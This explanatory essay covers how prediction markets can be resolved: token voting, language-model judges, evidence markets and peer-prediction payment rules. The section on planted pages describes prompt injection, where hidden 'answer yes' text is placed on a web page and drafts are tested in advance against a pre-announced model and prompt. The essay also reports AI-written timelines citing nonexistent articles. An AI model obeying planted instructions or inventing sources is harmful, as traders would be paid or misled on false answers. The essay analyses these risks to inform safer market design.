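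Bad wording makes dishonest voting cheaper. The holder in the earlier example has $2 million of tokens and $500,000 riding on a false answer. If she and her allies declared the wrong winner of a presidential election, the price of UMA might halve, and she would lose $1 million. If they gave a doubtful answer about a jacket, many people would think they were right, so the price might fall by only 2%, costing her $40,000. Other voters would also be more willing to join her, since they couldn't count on an honest majority to vote the other way.

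Polymarket may eventually use different judges for different kinds of questions. In October 2026 it was testing a new version of its system with modular oracles (Smith, 2026, *Polymarket Tests Protocol V2 for More Complex Prediction Markets*). This should make it easier to settle one contract with a price feed and another with a vote or a machine.

Choosing different voters won't help if none of them can find out the answer. UMA holders voting on the bombed nuclear site at Fordow, for example, had only the same public evidence as the traders. A trader with private knowledge of the site could profit from it only by sharing it with the voters in time, as with an expert panel.

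## Letting a language model or submitted evidence decide

A language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, can search the web and apply a contract's wording to the results within minutes. It also owns no tokens and has no bet on the answer. Several developers therefore want models to replace the staff, judges and token holders who now resolve markets.

### Fixing the judge in advance

In a16z crypto's *When prediction markets fail*, the political economist Andrew Hall describes how a language model could settle a contract. The contract's creator chooses a particular version of a model, the sources it may consult and the exact prompt (the written instructions it will receive). The creator records these choices on a blockchain, so nobody can change them later and traders can inspect them before they bet. When the contract ends, the exchange runs that model with that prompt and pays out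 according to the answer.

Unlike a token holder with a bet, the model can't profit from a false answer. Hall accepts that models make mistakes, but argues that traders can allow for predictable ones. Allowing for them keeps the bet fair but makes the price a worse forecast, as with any noisy proxy. If a model's only error is to miss 30% of small local events, traders who are 90% sure of such an event will pay only 63 cents for "yes".

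Fixed instructions can also give bad results. Hall describes a contract on when a US government shutdown would end. The contract followed the federal personnel office's website. The president signed the funding bill on 12 November 2025, but the office didn't update its site until the 13th, so traders who had bet on the 12th lost. A model instructed to follow that website would have given the same answer.

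Gensyn launched a platform called Delphi in April 2026, according to The Block's *a16z crypto-backed Gensyn launches Delphi, an AI-settled information markets platform*. Each market's creator picks a model and writes the prompt used to settle the market. Under Gensyn's instructions in *Settling a Market*, the creator later runs the prompt, pastes the response into a form and selects the outcome it indicates. The creator also keeps a position in the market, as Gensyn's *Building Delphi* explains, so the person who enters the result still has money at stake.

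If the creator has chosen a model that runs on another company's servers, the same prompt can produce different answers. If a false answer comes up one time in ten, a creator who runs the prompt ten times has a 65% chance of getting it at least once, and could paste in only that response.

Gensyn also offers models that anyone can rerun to check that they get the same result. These models have no internet access, so the creator has to look up the data and add it to the prompt. Gensyn's *How AI Settlement Works* gives the example of a contract on whether oil will exceed $120. If the creator enters the true price of $107, the model answers "no". If the creator enters $127, it answers "yes", and a rerun gives the same answer. Traders can catch the error only by looking up the price themselves.

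### Planted pages and hidden instructions

A dishonest trader who can't bribe the judge can try to change what the judge reads. Hall mentions a contract on territory in Ukraine that depended on an online map, which somebody allegedly edited to change how the contract resolved. As with any other proxy, tampering is profitable for anyone who has bet enough on the result.

A web page can also contain instructions meant for the model, such as "answer yes" written in white text on a white background. Developers train models to ignore such instructions, but the instructions sometimes work.

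Announcing the model and prompt in advance makes both attacks easier to prepare. An attacker can privately run the same model on draft pages until one produces the answer she wants. She can't test drafts this way on human judges whom the exchange chooses after trading closes. A trick that works on one market may also work on every other market that uses the same model.

Hall recommends drawing on many different sources, so that one planted story is less likely to decide the result. An exchange could also consult several models, but this helps only if the models don't all make the same mistakes.

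### How often models are right

Chainlink, the company whose price readings settle Polymarket's Bitcoin contracts, tested OpenAI's GPT-4o on 1,660 Polymarket questions that had each drawn more than $100,000 in trading. According to Chainlink's *Empirical Evidence in AI Oracle Development*, the system answered 89.3% of them correctly, including 99.7% of those on sports and 84.3% of those on politics. It did poorly on questions about counts and sequences, such as whether Elon Musk had tweeted about Dogecoin more than three times in March, partly because news articles rarely report such details.

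Since 2025, UMA has run a bot that suggests answers to live Polymarket questions without putting money behind them. Stocktwits' *UMA's Truth Bot Joins Polymarket, Accuracy Hits 95%* puts its accuracy at about 78% overall, and at 95% excluding complicated or time-sensitive questions. Polymarket's human proposers appear to do much better, though some of their answers go unchecked.

The most detailed test is Kota's *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026). It covers 1,189 Kalshi questions and three fairly small or old models: GPT-5 Nano (the results tables list GPT-4o instead), DeepSeek V3 and Llama 3.3. All received the same search results. Each was right 81% to 82% of the time, while answering "no" to every question would have scored 59%.

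Combining the models hardly helped. A majority vote was right 82.9% of the time, and giving more weight to confident answers raised this to 83.4%. If the models had made their mistakes independently, a majority would have been right about 91% of the time. But when DeepSeek was wrong, Llama was also wrong 77% of the time.

In all four of Kota's worked examples of these mistakes, the right answer was "yes" and the models answered "no":

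- None of the search results mentioned that Glen Powell would host *Saturday Night Live*, so the models concluded that he hadn't.
- The search for whether the S&P 500 share index had passed 6,699.99 points found only old forecasts.
- A contract asked whether a new law would cut at least $800 billion from Medicaid, the US health programme for people on low incomes. The models found estimates that implied about $825 billion, but no source confirmed that the bill had become law.
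- One model took a question about whether the word "Star" appears on a Taylor Swift album to be about a performer called Star. The other two missed the word in the lyrics.

In the first three cases, the models treated a lack of confirmation as evidence that nothing had happened. Models can also invent confirmation. Columbia Journalism Review's *Polymarket's AI is feeding users fabricated information* describes AI-written timelines on Polymarket's pages that linked to nonexistent Associated Press articles. The timelines give traders background and aren't used to settle contracts.

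Kota also let the models read each other's reasoning and reconsider. Accuracy in that version was only 76%, which Kota attributes to confident but mistaken models persuading the others to abandon correct answers. But most of the drop in accuracy must have another cause, because the models changed 45 right answers to wrong ones and 43 wrong answers to right ones, a net loss of two. Even on questions where they had agreed before seeing any arguments, they were right only 80% of the time, compared with 88% in the version without debate.

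Stronger models with live web access have done better. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026), Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues used three copies of Google's Gemini 3 Pro to resolve 1,499 questions, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 as a tiebreaker. An expert checked 100 of the answers and found four errors. Bosse and colleagues estimated the error rate at about 5%, with a plausible range of 1.6% to 9.8%.

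Part of the improvement comes from easier questions. A model wrote these, and the researchers kept only those that another model rated very certain to be resolvable by machine. But the best models of late 2026 are stronger than any tested here, so error rates on ordinary questions have probably fallen.

### Questions without an answer to find

A better model can't find evidence that doesn't exist, and it may give an answer anyway. The expert who checked the 100 answers thought three of the questions should have been cancelled because the required data weren't available. In one case, a government shutdown had stopped officials from collecting the data. The system cancelled one of the three questions and answered yes or no to the other two. Without the tiebreaker, the three copies of Gemini would not have cancelled any of the 1,499 questions.

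Kota's models had to answer yes or no, and Kota recommends letting them decline to answer. The Gemini result suggests that this option isn't enough, and that an exchange would have to test whether a model declines when it should.

Some questions require a decision about whom to believe. Hall's example is a contract on Venezuela's 2024 presidential election that drew more than $6 million in trading. The government declared Nicolás Maduro the winner, while the opposition and international observers alleged fraud. A prompt can tell the model to follow the official result or the consensus of credible reporting, but whoever writes that prompt has then largely decided whom to believe.

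### Sending doubtful cases to people

Kota proposes paying out automatically only when the three models agree and their average stated confidence is high. Staff or token holders would settle the rest.

| The three models | Questions | Share they got right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agree, with high confidence | 563 | 97.9% |
| Agree, with lower confidence | 415 | 75.4% |
| Disagree | 211 | 57.8% |

This rule would settle 47% of the questions by machine and get about 12 of them wrong. Kota chose the confidence threshold using these same questions, so the rule might do slightly worse on new ones. It also hasn't been tested against an attacker. Kota points out that if a planted page fools only two of the three models, the question would go to a person, but if it fools all three, the wrong answer could be accepted without human review.

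Checking the other 626 questions would take only about 136 hours at the expert's average of 13 minutes per question in the study by Bosse and colleagues. Doubtful cases would probably take longer. An exchange could also publish the automatic answers and let traders challenge them for a few hours, as Polymarket does with human proposals.

### Settling on evidence that traders submit

Many of these errors occurred because a search missed something that a trader may well have known. *Evidence Markets* (Hossain, Andrade and colleagues, 2026) proposes paying traders to submit evidence as well as bets, and using the evidence to settle the market if no outcome ever will.

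Their main example is a market for predicting which language model is better at some task. Each item of evidence is a test question with its correct answer, and it supports every model that answers it correctly. An item can therefore support both competing models or neither.

The market closes when it has collected K items. The exchange works out the share of items that support each answer, then draws the winner at random. A formula called the softmax sets the probabilities. For two answers, A and B, it is

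chance that A wins = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−(A's share − B's share) ÷ temperature))

where e is about 2.718 and the temperature is a number chosen by the sponsor. Suppose there are 100 items, the temperature is 0.1, and 60% of the items support A while 40% support B. A then has an 88% chance of winning. If only 59% support A and B still has 40%, A's chance is 87%, so that one item is worth about a percentage point.

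The draw limits what a trader can gain by hiding evidence. If the better-supported answer always won, one item of evidence could decide a close market. The exchange could instead pay 88 cents on every A contract, much like the fractional payouts that Freeman and colleagues proposed for human judges. This would give the same protection and the same average value with less risk.

A low temperature makes the result more decisive, but it also gives each item more influence in a close market. If a trader withholds an item that supports A, the next one to arrive may support B instead:

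| Temperature | Chance that A wins with 60% support against 40% | Fall in A's chance if one item in 100 switches from A to B in a tied market |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.02 | over 99.9% | 23 points |
| 0.05 | 98% | 10 points |
| 0.1 | 88% | 5 points |
| 0.5 | 60% | 1 point |
| 2 | 52% | 0.25 points |

Hossain and colleagues prove that, with two answers, a trader who holds a fraction w of the evidence can't change either answer's chance of winning by more than w ÷ (2 × temperature) by withholding some of it. To limit a trader who holds 20 of the 100 items to a change of five percentage points, the sponsor needs a temperature of 2. But at that temperature, A wins only 62% of the time even if every item supports A and none supports B.

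Hossain and colleagues reply that the sponsor can ignore the draw and count the evidence. That is true, but the price would then be a forecast of something close to a coin toss, and the market would mainly be a way to buy evidence.

### How the market pays for evidence

The payments come from the logarithmic market scoring rule, except that b falls as the quality of the collected evidence rises:

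payoff = new b × ln (new probability of the winning answer) − old b × ln (old probability of the winning answer)

Suppose the forecast is 50% and a trader's evidence lowers b from 100 to 95. If she leaves the forecast alone, she earns about $3.50 whichever answer wins, so even someone who dislikes risk has a reason to submit evidence. If she believes 70% and also moves the forecast there, she expects about $11.30, compared with about $8.20 for the same move without evidence. At a forecast of 90%, the evidence alone would earn her only about $1.60 on average, because less uncertainty remains.

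The sponsor still can't lose more than $69.3. The reward for evidence comes out of what later traders could have earned. Once b has fallen to 20, a trader who moves the forecast from 50% to 70% expects to earn only $1.6, so people who arrive late with knowledge but no new evidence have little reason to trade.

### What the proof assumes

If a real outcome settles the market, Hossain and colleagues prove that a trader does best by submitting all her evidence and reporting her true belief. If the evidence settles it, they prove the slightly weaker result that the sponsor can make the gain from withholding evidence as small as she likes by setting the temperature high enough.

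The proof covers only what a trader earns from her current trade. Suppose she already owns 300 A contracts and finds an item that supports B. In a tied market with a temperature of 0.1, submitting it could lower A's chance by five percentage points and cost her $15. If the reward for the item is $3.50, she will keep it to herself.

The proof also assumes that traders can withhold evidence but not forge it, and that they already have it without spending money or effort to get it. In the main example, a trader who has bet on one model could write 50 genuine test questions on subjects where that model excels, and so control half the evidence without forging any.

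Each accepted item also counts equally towards the result, because its quality affects only the payments. In a market on whether congestion charges reduce traffic, ten weak studies could outweigh one large trial.

Hossain and colleagues would have a language model check every submission to keep out forged, irrelevant and repeated items. Traders could bid for the right to challenge the model's decision, and the winner would stake money and submit a counter-argument. The same model would then review the case, and the challenger would lose the stake if the decision stayed the same. They avoid using other traders as checkers because those traders may have bets on the result, but they acknowledge that the model remains a central point of failure. A forged document or hidden instruction that fools the model could change both the payments and the outcome.

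The paper is purely theoretical. Two of its four authors work at Gensyn, which could try the design on Delphi.

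## Scoring a forecast against another person's forecast

When no judge, model or trader can find the answer, a sponsor can still pay forecasters by comparing their reports. Economists call this peer prediction. The sponsor scores each person's report against the report of another, called the reference forecaster. This method assumes that people who study the same question tend to agree more often than they would by chance, even if they never learn whether they were right.

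### Paying for closeness

Suppose the sponsor asks two traders for a probability and scores each with the quadratic rule, using the other's report as the proxy. In the running example, a trader who saw "yes" believes the probability is 70%. There is a 58% chance that the other trader also saw "yes" and will honestly report 70%, and a 42% chance that the other trader will report 30%. The average of those reports, weighted by their chances, is 53.2%, so she does best to report 53.2% rather than the 70% she believes.

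The reference forecaster can reason in the same way. If both adjust their reports like this, each will report either 53.2% or 46.8%, and the trader will expect the reference forecaster's report to average about 50.5%. Another round brings her to 50.1%. Each round leaves 16% of the previous distance from 50%, so both reports approach 50%, the number they would have given before seeing anything.

Waggoner and Chen (2014), in *Output Agreement Mechanisms and Common Knowledge*, prove that when two people each report an average and lose money according to the squared distance between their reports, reasoning about each other's reports always leads them to the estimate that follows from their common knowledge. Something is common knowledge if both people know it, both know that both know it, and so on. In one of the paper's examples, two players see the same picture and score when they type the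 same word. A player who recognises a woodcock may type "bird" because her partner may not know the species. That loss of detail is tolerable when labelling pictures, but a sponsor who pays for forecasts wants the knowledge that people don't share.

The result can be worse when people have to choose from a list. In another of Waggoner and Chen's examples, the answer is A with 40% probability and B with 60%. One player always knows which it is. The other is sometimes certain of B but otherwise leans slightly towards A. When the answer is B, the informed player thinks there is a 58% chance that her partner will say A, so she says A too. Since she now says A every time, her partner should do the same, so they both say A even when they are both certain of B.

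The pull towards the prior weakens if the reference forecaster has more independent evidence. If she had combined ten signals of her own, the trader in the running example would expect her to report about 65%. Srinivasan and colleagues prove that the remaining gap shrinks towards zero as the evidence grows. With only one peer, the sponsor has to change the payment instead. Waggoner and Chen show that no payment rule can guarantee more than common knowledge for every pattern of evidence, so any improvement requires an assumption about how people's evidence is related.

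### Predicting what the other person saw

In *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2004), each person reports only her signal. The sponsor uses it to predict the reference forecaster's signal, and scores this prediction with a proper scoring rule.

In the running example, a report of "yes" becomes a 58% prediction that the reference forecaster will report "yes", and a report of "no" becomes a 42% prediction of the same thing. With the logarithmic rule, b set to 100 and a starting point of 50%, a trader earns about $14.8 if the two reports match and loses about $17.4 if they don't. If she saw "yes", she expects to earn $1.29 by reporting "yes" and to lose $3.88 by reporting "no".

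Paying for matches would also have worked in this example, but it fails when one answer is much more common. In Miller and colleagues' own example, a product is equally likely to be good or bad. Buyers have a good experience with 85% of good products and 45% of bad ones. A buyer who has a bad experience still thinks there is a 54% chance that the next buyer will have a good one, so if she is paid only for matching, she will say hers was good. Under the logarithmic rule, her honest report would score −0.69 on average and a false one −0.75.

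The sponsor can add a constant to these scores so that nobody loses money, or multiply them to compensate traders for careful work. She can also combine the reports into a forecast. If seven traders report "yes" and three report "no", the probability of yes is about 97%.

To do any of this, the sponsor must know the prior and how often signals are right, and the traders must agree with her on both. Suppose she assumes a 50% prior when the traders' prior is 80%. A trader who sees "no" then thinks there is a 55% chance that her peer saw "yes". Under the payments above, the trader expects to gain 40 cents by reporting "yes" and to lose $3 by reporting "no". The sponsor has no obvious way to find these numbers for a question that nobody has asked before.

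The uninformative equilibria also remain. If all the traders say "yes", each collects $14.8, far more than they would earn by answering honestly. *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* (Kong, Schoenebeck and Ligett, 2016) notes that the truthful equilibrium doesn't usually pay the most.

### Rewarding agreement that is specific to the question

If people answer many similar questions, the sponsor can measure how often their answers would match regardless of the question. Dasgupta and Ghosh proposed a scheme in 2013 that pays people when they agree on the same question and deducts money when their answers to different questions match. If Alice and Bob both say "yes" about a particular study, Alice gains a dollar. If her answer also matches Bob's answer about an unrelated study, she loses a dollar.

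In the running example, the average scores are:

| Alice | Bob | Agree on the same question | Agree across different questions | Alice's average score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Honest | Honest | 58% | 50% | +8 cents |
| Always says "yes" | Honest | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Always says "yes" | Always says "yes" | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Says the opposite of what she saw | Honest | 42% | 50% | −8 cents |

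The scheme also works when one answer is much more common than the other. If the truth were yes for 80% of the questions and Bob were honest, a payment for simple matches would give Alice 62 cents for always saying "yes" and only 58 cents for answering honestly. After the subtraction, she would earn 5 cents for answering honestly and nothing for always saying "yes".

The sponsor doesn't need to know the prior, but she must assume that the questions are alike and that honest answers tend to agree. *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (Zhang, Pennock and colleagues, 2025) describes correlated agreement, an extension to questions with more than two answers. It rewards any pair of answers that occurs together on the same question more often than chance, so the sponsor has to know or estimate which pairs those are.

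Eight cents is a small average reward compared with the luck involved. Over ten questions, an honest Alice has roughly a 30% chance of finishing below zero, a risk she could avoid by always saying "yes". Over 100 questions, that chance falls to about 5%.

### How many questions it takes

Aznag, Bowers and colleagues (2026), in *Sample Complexity of Peer Prediction*, worked out how many questions two people must share if the sponsor assumes nothing about how their evidence is related, except that the relationship is the same for every question. They require that neither person can raise the average payment by distorting her answers, and that unrelated answers earn nothing on average. For yes/no answers, they found that

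- with three or fewer shared questions, only a payment that always averages zero meets these conditions
- with four or five, the only one that does is a rule devised by the computer scientist Yuqing Kong, apart from changes of scale
- with six or more, other rules become possible.

Kong's rule is easy to apply to four questions. The sponsor splits them into two pairs and scores each pair. A pair scores 1 if both people said "yes" to the same question and "no" to the other. It scores −1 if each person said "yes" once and "no" once but they disagreed on both questions. It scores 0 in every other case. The payment is the product of the two scores.

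In the running example, that averages 0.64 cents when a dollar is at stake. Four questions are enough to make honesty the best strategy on average, but far too few to tell a good forecaster from a lucky one. Aznag and colleagues give a version that uses any larger number of questions with as little noise as possible. They also describe another rule that needs fewer than three questions on average, though it sometimes needs many more.

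### Prizes, borderline evidence and rankings

These guarantees concern average scores, so they can fail when the sponsor pays prizes. Zhang and colleagues discuss a scheme that pays more for matching on a rare answer. Suppose 38% of honest answers are "no". Someone who always says "no" will match an honest peer on "no" 38% of the time, while an honest person will do so only about 17% of the time. Honesty still earns more on average, but always saying "no" gives a better chance of the highest payment, so it is the better strategy if only the highest payment wins a prize.

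The sponsor can fix this by turning each score into a chance of winning a fixed prize, but the reward then depends more on luck. Zhang and colleagues propose a less noisy method for yes/no questions. The sponsor decides in advance how many "yes" answers each person should have and randomly flips any surplus to "no", so nobody gains by giving the popular answer too often.

Evidence is also rarely a simple "yes" or "no". *Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports* considers reviewers who form a finely graded impression and report "high" if it exceeds a threshold. If the threshold is slightly above average, a reviewer whose impression barely exceeds it thinks her peer's is probably below it. When the sponsor pays for matching reports, she therefore reports "low", which effectively raises the threshold for everyone else. The next borderline reviewer then does the same, until everyone reports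 "low" about everything.

Subtracting agreement across questions can stop this drift. But the evidence often determines where the cutoff settles, regardless of the one the sponsor announced. She may ask which studies have at least a 90% chance of replicating and receive answers that reflect a different cutoff. The paper suggests asking for "low", "medium" or "high" and converting the answers afterwards, which gives her more control.

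The case against paying for simple agreement does not apply to rankings. *Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) proposes paying reviewers for each pair of items they put in the same order as a colleague. Even a reviewer with an unusual opinion of a grant proposal has reason to think a colleague is more likely to agree with her than disagree about any given pair. Honesty is therefore an equilibrium, even for people who dislike risk or care only about reaching a prize threshold.

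The proof requires that nobody favours particular proposals before reading them, so it may not apply if a proposal comes from a famous laboratory. Reviewers could also agree to rank everything alphabetically. A sponsor who asks forecasters to rank questions from most to least likely learns the order but not the probabilities.

### Correcting for the reference forecaster's mistakes

Yang Liu, Juntao Wang and Yiling Chen developed surrogate scoring rules, which are meant to pay people for their reported probabilities as if the sponsor knew the true outcome. The rules treat the reference forecaster's answer as a noisy proxy for that outcome and correct for its error rates.

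Let m and f again be the false-negative and false-positive rates, this time of the reference answer. If a forecast would earn Y when the truth is yes and N when it is no, the sponsor pays

[(1 − f) × Y − m × N] ÷ (1 − f − m) if the reference answer is "yes"

[(1 − m) × N − f × Y] ÷ (1 − f − m) if the reference answer is "no"

On average, these payments equal Y when the truth is yes and N when it is no. In an ordinary market, the trader who moves the price from 50% to 70% wins $33.6 or loses $51.1. If the reference answer is one person's signal, with a 30% error rate in each direction, she instead wins about $97 or loses about $115. She believes the reference answer has a 58% chance of being yes, so she still expects to make about $8.2, and 70% is still her best report.

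The swings are larger because the reference is poor. If the sponsor instead uses the majority answer of 11 people with independent signals, the error rate falls to about 8%, and the trader wins about $42 or loses about $59.

The sponsor can estimate the error rates from the answers alone if she has many questions and at least three people. Suppose half of all answers are "yes", each pair of people both say "yes" on 29% of questions, and all three do on 18.5%. If the three are equally accurate and make their mistakes independently, then either each is right 70% of the time or each is wrong 70% of the time. The sponsor needs outside knowledge to rule out the second possibility.

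Independence is a stronger assumption. If all three copy the same newspaper, they will agree on everything, so the sponsor will conclude that they never make mistakes, and the correction will treat whatever the newspaper reported as true.

Wang, Liu and Chen used surrogate scores and other peer-prediction scores to identify the better forecasters in 14 sets of human forecasts. Giving those forecasters more weight made the combined forecasts more accurate. But as in Witkowski and colleagues' study, the researchers calculated the scores afterwards, so the forecasters had no reason to manipulate them.

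### Competitions with noisy outcomes

Scoring forecasts against each other can help even when the sponsor knows the outcome, because scores based on outcomes depend partly on luck. Suppose an event has a 5% chance of happening, and it happens. A good forecaster who said 6% has a squared error of 0.88, while a poor one who said 30% has a squared error of 0.49. In a short competition, a few such events can decide the winner.

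Srinivasan, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WOMAC*, score each contestant against a combination of the other contestants' forecasts. WOMAC stands for "wisdom of the most accurate crowd". To score one contestant on one question, the organiser

1. sets aside her forecasts and the outcome of that question
2. uses the other questions to find the combination of other contestants that best predicted the outcomes, such as the average of the top few
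3. applies that combination to the question she set aside, and measures how far the contestant was from it.

If the combined forecast in the example is 4%, the good forecaster's error is 0.0004 and the poor one's is 0.07. On real forecasting data, WOMAC predicted contestants' scores and ranks on other questions better than the usual method.

The researchers also hoped to reduce the incentive to exaggerate in contests with a single winner. When many forecasts are close together and the outcome is likely to be far from them, a contestant can raise her chance of winning to nearly half by reporting a number just outside the cluster. The researchers prove that honest reporting can be an equilibrium if the organiser scores people against the true probability, but they have no such proof for WOMAC, which uses only an estimate of that probability.

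WOMAC needs outcomes to set each forecaster's weight, but it doesn't use a question's own outcome to score forecasts on that question. A sponsor could therefore try learning the weights from questions that resolve and applying them to questions that never will. She would have to assume that the same people are good at forecasting both kinds, and contestants might again shift their forecasts towards what they expected the combined forecast to be.

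### A Halloween experiment

In *Trick or Treat* (2014), Gao, Mao and colleagues tested whether people paid by peer prediction tell the truth. They recruited nearly 2,000 workers online and told them a story about children visiting a house on Halloween. The house gave out M&M's either 20% or 70% of the time, with equal probability, and gummy bears otherwise. Each player privately received a sweet and told a clown which kind it was. The clown paid the players according to their claims.

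Groups of three or four played 20 or 30 rounds. Players couldn't talk, but they could see a summary of the others' earlier claims. Another 411 people played alone for a flat payment of 90 cents a round.

| Payment rule | Average pay if all are honest | Pay if all make the same claim | Result by the end |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Matching pays, most of all for M&M's | $0.91 | $1.50 or $1.20 | All claimed M&M's in about 46% of games; all were honest in 5% or fewer |
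| Matching pays equally for both sweets | $0.98 | $1.50 | All claimed gummy bears in 36% of games; all were honest in under 4% |
| Anyone gains by breaking a unanimous claim | $0.90 | $0.80 | No group was honest; under 5% settled on three claims against one |
| Unanimous claims pay very little | $0.50 | $0.15 | No group was honest; under 2% all claimed M&M's |
| Flat payment | $0.90 | $0.90 | Two thirds of players were honest in every round |

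Players found the profitable uninformative equilibria without speaking to each other. When Gao and colleagues made those equilibria unattractive, players stopped using them but didn't become honest. Under the rule that penalised unanimous claims, more than half of the players chose nearly at random.

This is strong evidence against assuming that people will choose the truthful equilibrium just because it exists. It is weaker evidence for flat payments, because forecasting takes effort and looking at a sweet doesn't. A forecaster guaranteed 90 cents has no reason to spend an afternoon reading studies. Gao and colleagues similarly suggest that peer prediction may suit tasks where honesty takes much more effort than strategic play.

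The instructions also explicitly allowed false claims, and groups of three or four could learn each other's habits. Coordination would be harder if the sponsor picked a different stranger as the reference forecaster each time. The experiment didn't test the schemes that subtract agreement across questions. Under those schemes, always naming the same sweet would have earned nothing.

### Agreeing on a cheap cue

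Those schemes have a different weakness. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016) point out in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* that people can observe more than one thing about whatever they are judging. A student grading an essay, for example, can see its length at a glance. If all students give high marks to long essays, their marks will vary from essay to essay and match almost perfectly without anyone reading the essays.

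Forecasters could say "yes" whenever a question has an even number of letters and "no" otherwise. If half of the questions do, two people who follow this rule will agree on every question and on 50% of pairs of different questions. Each would earn 50 cents on average, compared with 8 cents for honest forecasting. Surrogate scores would also reward them, because perfect agreement looks like perfect accuracy.

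Gao and colleagues prove that this problem is general. If a scheme uses only people's reports and doesn't depend on knowing how their evidence is distributed, then in some situations everyone will prefer to report a cue that takes little effort to observe, because the reports don't show which observations they are based on. A sponsor can remove some cues by hiding authors' names and standardising formatting, but forecasters must be able to read the question, so its wording can still serve as a cue.

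Forecasters can earn more by using the cue than by forecasting honestly, even if most others don't use it. Suppose the sponsor chooses reference forecasters at random from a large pool, and a share s of the pool uses the cue. In the running example, a forecaster who uses the cue earns 50 × s cents on average, while an honest forecaster earns 8 × (1 − s). Once more than about 14% of the pool uses the cue, those who use it earn more than honest forecasters, even before counting the work they save.

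Organised groups do attack such schemes. Replication Markets based its survey prizes on a peer-prediction method developed at Harvard. In its eighth round, the organisers discovered a coordinated attack that accounted for about a third of the surveys. If they had missed it, the attackers would have won some prizes and changed some forecasts, but fewer of each than the organisers had feared.

### Spot checks with and without peer scores

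Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown argue that a sponsor who can check some answers would often do better to pay a flat amount for the rest than to score them by peer prediction.

Suppose the sponsor pays $100 times the difference between same-question and cross-question agreement. Honest pairs then earn an average of $8, and pairs who use the cue earn $50. Studying a question costs a forecaster $1. When the sponsor checks an answer, she compares it with the truth instead of another person's report. In that case, honest forecasters earn an average of $20, and those who use the cue earn nothing.

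If unchecked answers earn a flat amount, studying is profitable as long as the chance of a check times $20 exceeds $1, so the sponsor has to check only 5% of questions, whatever other forecasters do. If unchecked answers earn peer scores instead, the group earns more by using the cue until the sponsor checks about 69% of questions. Gao and colleagues prove that, for every peer-prediction scheme they examined, making the truthful equilibrium the most profitable requires at least as many checks as the flat payment does. They had earlier used spot checks with flat payments for peer grading in a large university class, and report that this worked well over three years.

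This comparison sets a demanding standard for peer prediction. If forecasters don't coordinate on a cue, peer scores can reward honest work without any checks. The comparison also leaves out the cost of payments, which is reasonable for a teacher who awards marks but less so for a sponsor who pays dollars. The sponsor could save money by paying only for randomly checked answers, but forecasters who dislike risk may prefer peer scores, which earn them something for every question.

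Another design combines peer scoring with direct checks. Gao and colleagues describe a proposal by de Alfaro and colleagues that arranges students in layers. Teachers check the top layer, and each lower layer earns money or marks for agreeing with the one above it. If the checks make the top layer honest, honesty is the best choice for the next layer, and so on down. Students have to know which layer they are in, and those at the top face closer scrutiny than the rest. The design also needs questions that somebody can check. Nobody can check the effect of a congestion charge that the council rejected, so there would be no way to keep the top layer honest.

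## Paying for answers that are more common than people predict

A sponsor who has only one question and can't check any answers can still also ask people to predict how the others will answer. The behavioural economist Drazen Prelec built a payment rule on this idea in 2004 and named it the Bayesian truth serum. The sponsor doesn't have to know the prior or how often signals are right, which she would need to know to score a report against a single peer.

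### An answer and a prediction

Each person gives an answer and predicts what share of the group will choose each option. Frank, Cebrian and colleagues (2017), in *Validating Bayesian truth serum in large-scale online human experiments*, set out the two scores that she receives:

information score = ln (actual share who gave her answer ÷ average predicted share for that answer)

prediction score = the sum, over all the options, of actual share × ln (her predicted share ÷ actual share)

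The information score uses the geometric mean of the predictions, which comes from averaging their logarithms. The prediction score is zero for a perfect prediction and negative for any other.

In a large, honest crowd from the running example, people who saw "yes" predict that 58% will say "yes", and people who saw "no" predict 42%. If the true answer is yes, 70% of the crowd says "yes", but the geometric mean of the predictions is about 53%. "Yes" therefore has an information score of ln (0.70 ÷ 0.53), or about +0.28. "No" gets 30% of the answers, while the geometric mean of the predictions for it is about 46%, so it scores about −0.43. The scores swap if the true answer is no.

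| Someone who saw "yes" | If the true answer is yes (70% likely) | If it is no (30% likely) | Average information score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Says "yes" | +0.28 | −0.43 | +0.07 |
| Says "no" | −0.43 | +0.28 | −0.22 |

At $100 a point, she expects to earn about $7 by answering honestly and to lose $22 by lying.

The rule works because people can use their own evidence to estimate what others saw. A person who saw "yes" thinks "yes" signals are probably common, so she expects 58% of people to say "yes". But she knows that those who saw "no" will predict a lower figure, so she expects the average prediction to be only about 51%. She therefore thinks the crowd will underestimate how many people agree with her. Likewise, someone who saw "no" expects the crowd to underestimate how many people will say "no".

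People tend to think their own opinion is more common than others think it is. This is a reasonable inference from limited evidence, although psychologists at first regarded it as a bias, the false-consensus effect. It also means that people with unpopular opinions have no need to hide them. For example, an answer that 20% of people give scores +0.69 if the average prediction was 10%.

### Coordinating and cheating

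If everyone says "yes" and predicts that everyone else will, the actual and predicted shares are both 100%, so the information score is zero. Following a shared rule, such as saying "yes" to questions with an even number of letters, also scores zero, because people who know the rule will predict its result. *An Information Theoretic Framework For Designing Information Elicitation Mechanisms That Reward Truth-telling* (Kong and Schoenebeck, 2016) restates Prelec's theorem that honesty is an equilibrium and earns a higher average information score than any other equilibrium.

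However, the theorem covers only the information score. If the two scores have equal weight, everybody's pay adds up to zero, which *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum* (Weaver and Prelec, 2013) describes as a zero-sum contest. An honest person in the running example gains 0.07 on average from her answer and loses 0.07 from her prediction, so she breaks even. She would also break even if everybody always said "yes", and she could skip the research. The sponsor can make honesty more profitable by halving the weight on predictions. At $100 a point, an honest person would then gain about $3.50 on average, but the sponsor would have to fund that gain.

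Even then, people can earn more from a shared first impression than from research. Suppose everyone answers on impulse and nine in ten give the same answer, but nobody knows beforehand which answer that will be. The average information score is then about 0.15, twice what the honest crowd earns.

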